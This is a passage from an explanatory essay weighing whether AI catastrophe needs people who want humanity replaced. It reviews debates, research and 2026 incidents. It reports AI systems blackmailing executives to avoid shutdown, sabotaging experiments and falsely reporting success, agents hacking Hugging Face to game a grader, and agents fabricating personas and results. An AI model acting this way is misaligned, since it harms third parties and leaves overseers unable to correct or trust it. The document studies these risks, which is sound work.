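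On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on the grounds that such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns everything, even human bodies, into paperclips.

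In the first of his letter's four arguments, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit from animals to people to superintelligence. Any intelligent system, he wrote, is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that a later model will eventually surpass humans. He added that the AI systems that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each. He also reminded Pinker of his 2022 guess that larger models would keep failing at simple puzzles, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 could solve that puzzle.

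Alexander's argument is clearly stronger here. It requires only that AI keep improving at the things that matter until it is better than people, not that intelligence be one substance or have no limit. Pinker's point about experiment still holds, but it is a reason to expect a slower takeover, and MIRI accepts a version of it. Neither point bears on what a highly capable system would try to do, so someone could agree with everything Alexander says about GPT-9 and still think it would just answer questions.

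In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, in which an AI cures most diseases and waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It later kills nearly all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Pinker tells the story as an example of the forecasts he does not find credible. It also closely fits the argument above, since the AI behaves well until it can win and kills people because they are obstacles.

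Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, he called such numbers "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith admitted much the same about his own estimates. But an estimate that varies with mood may still never come near zero. Alexander's worry also isn't eccentric. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI.

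Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that the two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what kind of thing the machine is. When Pinker discussed the subject a few days later on Shermer's podcast *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), the first question was still whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

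### Whether training instils human values

A more technical objection is that training shapes a system's goals well. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this case in "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023). Most children grow up with roughly the values of the people around them, even though parents and teachers can't see inside a child's brain or adjust it directly. Engineers can inspect every number in a network, and training can change all of them at once. The system also learns from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of moral judgements. Belrose and Pope expect it to pick up ordinary human values well before it is capable enough to be dangerous. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

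Their strongest argument is against MIRI's comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't inspect an early human, find a dangerous craving and remove it, whereas AI developers can try to do this with their systems. Carlsmith, who takes the danger more seriously, also thinks it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot.

An engineer can print out a network's billions of numbers, though, and still have no idea what it is aiming for. A system that learns about human values also won't necessarily act on them. MIRI points out that a system can answer an ethics test exactly as its developers wish without having human values, much as a con man can explain what honesty is. In the coding example, the agent hides the flaw even though it can predict what the customer would want.

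Belrose and Pope may still be right that a good outcome is much more likely. Training has produced systems that are helpful most of the time. But a 1% chance that a system takes over when nobody wanted it to is enough to refute the claim that a catastrophe requires people who choose to replace humanity with machines.

### Four ways to survive

Another reason for hope is that an unintended catastrophe requires several separate protections to fail. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

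- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

They compare the four protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a catastrophe gets through only where the holes line up. If each protection had a 40% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

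The failures may well not be independent. A race between companies or countries would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for work on alignment and oversight. In the extreme case where the same conditions caused every protection to fail, the probability of catastrophe would be the full 40%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden of proof on optimists, who must say which of the four stories they are relying on. Each story has its own difficulty. AI has improved quickly and attracts huge amounts of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau look unlikely. A worldwide ban would require countries to give up something each of them wants. Powerful systems may come into conflict with people over scarce resources and over people's plans to control those systems. Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist, and the three philosophers consider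 a period of a few thousand years. Even if oversight had only a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

They also define survival more broadly than this discussion does. Their definition would include a world in which AI held all political power but left people free in their private lives. That world would be a catastrophe under the definition used here if people could never take the power back.

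All four protections can fail without anyone wanting humanity replaced. Scientists may find no technical obstacle to more powerful AI. Diplomats who fear extinction may still fail to agree on a ban, engineers may misjudge what a system has learned, and the people monitoring it may miss the warning signs. A successionist could also weaken any of these protections on purpose, for example by lobbying against a ban or disabling a monitor.

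### What would save the necessity claim

The necessity claim is false if all of the following can be true together, in a world where nobody's wish to replace humanity plays a part:

1. People can build an AI system capable of defeating their efforts to stop it.
2. Training can leave that system with a goal that its makers didn't intend.
3. Gaining or keeping power would serve that goal, and the system would act accordingly.
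4. People release or rely on the system, either because they think it is safe or because they accept the risk.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The steps leading to a catastrophe that nobody wanted don't have to be likely. To defend the claim that an AI catastrophe requires successionists, people who choose to replace humanity with machines, someone has to show that at least one step is impossible without them. Belrose and Pope argue only that a harmful goal is improbable. Pinker's doubts about superintelligence, if correct, would rule out a system that could win, but successionists couldn't build one either, so there would be little to fear from anyone. Only the claim that someone must build in a drive to dominate could make successionists necessary, and it fails because people could build in that drive for other reasons and because a system could seek power without it.

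A defender could still say that an unintended catastrophe is possible but too unlikely to matter, with less than one chance in 10,000. If we grant the first two of Carlsmith's premises and drop the last, which isn't needed here, three remain: that safe systems are much harder to build, that unsafe ones do enormous damage, and that the damage grows until humanity is powerless. For the product of their probabilities to be that small, they would have to average less than about 5% each. Carlsmith gave them 40%, 65% and 40%. Someone who thinks he was far too pessimistic could halve all three and still get 1.3%, more than 100 times the defender's figure.

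Even if a catastrophe doesn't require people who want machines to replace humanity, they could still be the main threat. This second claim is harder to refute because it depends on how likely the other routes to catastrophe are. If misaligned systems had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without such help, people who favour replacement would have to add more than ten percentage points of risk to account for most of the total.

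## What tests and real incidents show about unintended behaviour

If training can give an AI system a goal that nobody chose, today's weaker systems should already show signs of it. Researchers have looked for such signs in experiments for years. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations' computers during tests their makers had thought were routine.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

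In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the retrained model's answers said that AI should enslave humans.

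When the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on computer security, the model stayed normal, so the insecure code alone didn't cause this. Plausibly, the first set of examples taught the model to imitate the kind of person who would give someone insecure code without telling them.

GPT-4o expressed support for rule by machines even though nobody had trained it to, so an AI system can express that view without a successionist teaching it. But expressing the view is much easier than enslaving people, and the model gave far fewer bad answers on a broader set of questions. The researchers also chose the harmful training examples themselves, whereas a company would try to keep such examples out of its training.

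Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is harder for companies to prevent because they can't always tell when a model has cheated. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

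Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise worked better. It cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so their experiment shows that the problem can arise in realistic training, but not how often it does.

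### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated workplaces

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model managed a fictional company's email, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The models had a business goal, but nobody had asked them to blackmail anyone or to protect themselves. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

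Later Claude models did much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of how it trained them, lists blackmail among several problems that appeared in the Claude 4 generation. The improvement is real, but a developer who knows exactly which behaviour a test measures can fix that behaviour and miss similar ones.

New tests did find other failures. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled the agent's objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it prevented the experiment from having any effect, reported that everything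 had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. Many of the others changed or blocked the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 thus interfered less than Opus 4.6, though the decline wasn't steady across versions, and 20 runs are too few to tell 4.7 and 4.8 apart. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on some of them, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5.

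An agent that openly blocks an experiment on ethical grounds is overriding the people in charge, even if its action seems admirable. They would have no reason to expect its judgement to be good every time. Secret sabotage is worse because it also stops them from correcting the agent's mistakes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running routine tests of how well its models could hack. Most of the agents involved in what followed were copies of a research model the company had never meant to release. The agents had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software, and their instructions ruled out other methods. They were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet.

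About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They obtained private records and software over several days. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had written.

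The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the programs couldn't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents that were stuck began looking for a way to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they thought an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them for using a forbidden method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that grader.

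No such grader existed. As METR understands it, OpenAI checked only the answers, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR tracked through this period joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. At least 20% showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people.

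Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. When an experiment might reveal something about the grader but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran it, other agents usually looked for volunteers with little time left, but they also persuaded one that still had plenty. It hesitated, then decided that its chance of passing might already be close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." This fits the broader idea of instrumental convergence, though not the picture of an AI intent on its own survival. The agents sought access, information and allies because these would help with a goal, and some accepted being shut down for the same reason. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain their loyalty.

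OpenAI's staff wanted to measure hacking ability, not to attack another company. But they had some warning, because agents had gained unauthorised control of an internal system in June and caused an outage on July 4. The company investigated, paused some tests, made repairs and approved a restart on July 7. Agents were communicating again the next day. If the people who approved the restart believed the repairs were enough, they made an ordinary decision that turned out badly.

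Training may also have contributed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that it had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes two incidents on the same day later in July, in which agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said this activity was aimed at the automated systems that evaluated the models.

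METR's account has limits. Its team had six days on site and more text than people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing the agents' actions too charitably. They also couldn't question the research model that supplied the rest of the agents, and their remit didn't include asking whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

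### False identities and a mistaken simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident on July 28. It had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had let them use the internet to download tools. Some of them targeted real people and organisations instead. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

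Seven models made 122 attempts at the challenge, and AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 attempts. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the attempts weren't fully independent, and 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions on its own.

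AISI's staff had neither asked for deception nor forbidden it. OpenAI notes that the staff had authorised attacks only on the simulated network but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that the challenge had no permitted solution. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

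Anthropic found four more incidents in its records, in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. People had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment, because attacking a real company while believing it to be fictional is a different mistake from attacking one known to be real. Even so, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its models as well as its security. It said the models had shown motivated reasoning, which means arguing oneself into a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

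Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. But most of the records came from settings where a model had little opportunity to attack anyone. Claude also did much of the searching, and an earlier search had missed one of the four.

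### Whether the tests are too contrived

Many people doubt that a model's behaviour in a fictional office is good evidence of what it would do in a real one. The blackmail scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and few options besides blackmail. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might have been continuing the story. The researchers were also looking for failures, and someone who tries enough scenarios will eventually find one in which a model misbehaves.

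This is a good reason not to treat the 96% as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to ignore the tests, because suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave worse. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it said it was being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear pattern in 2026. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it raised the possibility of a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

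Good test results are also harder to interpret when models can detect that they are being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers revisited the British incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause may be better training, or the models may have detected the evaluation.

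Part of the objection does not apply to the summer's incidents. No researcher had invented a scenario to test whether agents would attack Hugging Face, and the maintainer who refused the malicious code was a real person. The agents at OpenAI also had an ordinary motive, getting a passing grade, whereas the simulated agents had a dramatic reason to misbehave.

The incidents still happened in artificial conditions. The agents had been assigned to hack something, and the developers had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. Hacking the wrong target is less surprising from such an agent than from an accounting program. The impossible tasks also increased the incentive to cheat, although people also set impossible tasks at work, usually without realising it.

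Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than hacking tests, though these incidents did little damage. The Decoder reports that a METR study of agents used inside four large AI companies, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or hiding what they had done. In a public case that Lynch and colleagues describe, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

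### Why the present risk looks low

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their fairly brief review relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but asked for no deletions.

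The reason for the low estimate matters because capabilities are rising, and the risk can grow even if models become no more misaligned. The risk that a system takes control is the probability that it would try multiplied by the probability that it would succeed if it tried. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 10% and 0.1%, which makes the risk one in 10,000. If a later system is just as likely to try but has a 20% chance of success, the risk is 2%, or 200 times as high.

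METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to the company's data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The 2026 incidents match parts of the route to an unintended catastrophe and not others:

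| Step toward catastrophe | What happened in the incidents | What did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| A system can defeat efforts to stop it | Agents broke into real organisations | Agents kept control once defenders responded |
| It has a goal its makers didn't intend | Agents pursued a passing grade by forbidden means | Agents showed a lasting goal beyond their tasks |
| It seeks power to achieve that goal | Agents gathered access, information and allies | Agents tried to take control of society |
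| People release it or rely on it | Companies ran thousands of agents at once | Companies gave them control of vital systems |
| Nobody stops it in time | Agents at AISI acted for about three days before an alarm | Every human check failed |

The largest gap is in the second row. A passing grade is a limited goal, and an agent with that goal might well have stopped once it passed. A catastrophe would need a more capable system with a goal that gave it reason to continue, and no incident shows how likely training is to produce such a system. People who expect a catastrophe have a stronger case than when they had only theory, but they are still extrapolating from small unintended harms to a vastly larger one.

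### Looking for evidence of deliberate replacement

Nobody in these accounts appears to have wanted machines to replace humanity. The people who set up the tests wanted to find out what the models could do, in several cases so that others could prepare for the danger. The incidents therefore show that AI agents can do serious, unauthorised harm without help from a successionist.

To test the other threat model equally directly, one would look for people who try to use AI to replace humanity and see how far they get. The best-known similar attempt was ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's technology. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the internet for powerful weapons and posted about its plans on Twitter, but it accomplished nothing. The project may have been a joke, and its stated goal didn't mention replacing humanity with a worthy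 successor. Still, it shows that someone will give an AI such an instruction when doing so requires no sacrifice.

Researchers can also test whether models would help a person who meant harm. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to help him mislead his investors about a $35,000 payment to himself. The model sent out his misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to invent board approval for it. In a different run, it disobeyed him and warned the investors. A successionist would need much more help than the founder did, but he could likewise divide his plan into requests that each looked harmless.

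Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and judges the risk from it to be low. It argues for this in no more than a page, compared with nearly forty pages for its claims about other misalignment. That may be reasonable for a company assessing its own models, since it has far more data on how they behave than on what its employees secretly want.

The lack of recorded attempts at replacement is only weak evidence that successionists are harmless. A researcher can run a model 20 times and read what it wrote, but can't test the founder of an AI company this way. Someone who planned to replace humanity would also have good reason to wait for a powerful enough system, so there might be nothing to observe until then. A misaligned AI waiting for its chance would be similarly hard to detect, but systems that didn't wait have already provided examples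 of unintended harm.

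## Losing control through many ordinary decisions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were breaking rules, and people could shut them out after noticing the break-in. People could also lose control of society even if no AI system rebelled and nobody wanted humans replaced. This could happen through many decisions that each look sensible, such as automating a warehouse or letting an AI system draft a law.

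### When society no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of this route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI ended it, votes and purchases would also lose much of their force.

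Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living. They are paid because others need their work, and their spending gives businesses a reason to supply what they want. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of that pay disappears, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

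Humans can lose control to machines without any executive wanting that to happen. A company whose managers check every decision will lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Students have less reason to train for jobs they expect to vanish, so employers later find fewer people to hire and automate sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes an earlier stage, in which teams of humans working with AI outcompete people working without it. If those teams let the AI's values replace their own and still do better business, human values will shape less of the work even while humans hold the jobs.

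People might still live well on dividends or state payments while AI systems made nearly all economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which machines outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford food even though the economy is booming.

Ideas have also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers' society tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology could thrive even while the people around it suffer. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users shared its outbursts in early 2023, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

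*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites as evidence the claim that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics. The evidence for that claim is mixed. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and the users' political attitudes barely changed.

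Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on the taxes of skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the revenue, the police and the clerks, and protests would then no longer threaten the government. Elections might continue, but the winners would depend on AI for advice, drafting and even finding out what the law was.

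Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens. Those citizens lack political power more than money, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose control than that they would lose their income. Norway has remained a democracy with plenty of oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

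Even a healthy government may be unable to rescue people from an economy that has stopped serving them, because the government would be losing its own reasons to serve them too. Suppose that most jobs disappear, and parliament taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Citizens then depend on the state, while the state depends on the companies and needs very little from the citizens. The companies can use their profits to lobby against the tax and promote automation, much as tobacco companies used theirs to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Voters who get their news and friendship from AI systems may not object.

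### An extinction nobody planned

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which this loss of control ends in unintentional omnicide. Customers come to prefer AI to human staff because it is more patient. Humanoid robots become common helpers, and many people consider them friends. Some countries grant them legal rights because owning an intelligent being looks like slavery. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons, do almost every job better than people, and come to outnumber people as customers and voters.

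Farmland now earns more under solar panels than under wheat, so food runs short. In some regions pollution rises because it doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to get their way. Some turn violent and the machines kill them as pests, while most of the others starve.

Somebody could defend almost every human decision in the story. The customer wants a quick answer, the voter wants to end an injustice, and the landowner takes the better offer. "Unintentional" describes the famine well but not the killing of the protesters, which the machines presumably intend.

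The story also depends on robots earning and spending their own money. If people had kept ownership of the machines, the income from the solar panels would have gone to humans, who would have spent some of it on food.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, disputes the whole argument. It argues that even if human work became worthless, shareholders would still receive income from their shares, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. As long as people had most of the money, they would also decide which films and AI companions sold.

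Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. A waiter who loses his savings can still earn next month's rent, but someone who lives on dividends depends on the state to enforce her claim to them, and the state would no longer need her. Many people also own no shares. Even on the critique's account, wealth would end up with a small fraction of humanity.

Another hope is that people and AI will go on needing each other, and so will both gain from trade. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this with a model in which the two sides bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the output that an AI could achieve without people, as a fraction of what it could achieve with their help. Let *h* be the share of resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people and they can't threaten it, a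 deal can leave both sides better off only if

*h* < 1 − θ.

Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only one-fifth of them to live as well as before, and *h* is 0.2. An AI that could produce only half as much without people would gain from any deal in which it gave up less than 50% of the resources, which leaves plenty of room to agree. An AI that could produce 90% as much alone would give up less than 10%, and people would end up worse off than before. Since the AI's raw capability doesn't appear in the formula, the result depends on how much the AI still needs people.

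This model applies to AI systems that pursue their own goals. As Mohseni points out, if the systems faithfully served their owners, everyone else would be bargaining with those owners. The critique's best argument is that it is hard to see how the presidents and company heads who controlled the leading systems would lose power if those systems gave them honest advice. They could ask where events were heading, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. The critique's guess is therefore that the disempowerment of all humans even with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

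That is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power this way, but most people still could. If a few dozen people ruled permanently with the help of machine police, humanity as a whole would have lost power over its future. Even these rulers would not need to be successionists, since they might simply want to be rich and in charge.

People can also vote and regulate while the change is under way. A slow decline gives more warning than a sudden takeover, and according to the critique, people will probably understand the problem much better once it begins. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the original paper, warns that "gradual" may still mean only a few years. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would have a reason to evade limits on AI because the limits would cost money, and that countries that adopted them could fall behind others. They expect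 these limits to work mostly as stopgaps.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios portray people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so Jedlička doubts they would all decline in the same way.

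People would probably resist losing power. But a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and workers who broke machines in the past didn't stop mechanization. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people lose power permanently only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while workers and voters still have something to withhold.

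### A race between two companies

Even people who see the danger and have the power to stop may carry on because of a competitor. Suppose two companies are developing superintelligence, and each can be cautious or race. If both are cautious, there is no risk of catastrophe and each expects to earn $50 billion. Each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it will earn $80 billion and its rival $10 billion. If both race, the risk is 20%, and they will again split the market and earn $50 billion each if there is no catastrophe.

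Multiplying the earnings by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these expected values, with company A's first. The numbers are invented.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A is cautious** | 50, 50 | 9, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 9 | 40, 40 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 72 instead of 50 if B is cautious, and 40 instead of 9 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 40, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both were cautious. They also create a 20% chance of catastrophe, which neither wants. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives an AI version, in which an executive fears that a rival will win nearly all the business if she finishes her safety work and the rival doesn't.

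The companies here count a catastrophe only as lost income. Suppose instead that their leaders dread extinction and count a catastrophe as a loss of 250. Racing alone is now worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 250, or 47, which is less than the 50 from joint caution, so neither company would race if it trusted the other to stay cautious. But if B races anyway, A does better by racing too (−10) than by staying cautious (−16). Two leaders who dread extinction can therefore both race because each expects the other to.

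Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more realistic model, where two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, they slow down out of self-interest. If it is intermediate, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

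Real people don't always behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers raced over several rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and immediately paid more, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. That chance could reach a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and tended to make more of them when they were behind.

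Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test the effects of the opponent's moves or of falling behind, so these results need repeating. The setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that warning developers about the size of the risk may change their behavior less than showing them that their rivals have slowed down.

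### Builders who think it could kill everyone

Some of the people in the real race say it could end in disaster. *Anthropic's warning to the world* (Axios, January 26, 2026) reported on a long essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. In September, Jacob Coxon said on leaving Anthropic that the people building these systems believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026).

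Trent regards Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but they seem to match fears that employees express privately. This matters because if the people who make the warnings didn't believe them, they wouldn't be taking a known risk. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources told her that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and others thought the problem was fixable. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

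OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff. Still, they show that executives who carry on would find it hard to claim they weren't told.

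In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for building AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that if companies like his held back, they might leave AI to authoritarian powers. But he calls building it too fast "reckless" and wants the whole industry to slow down.

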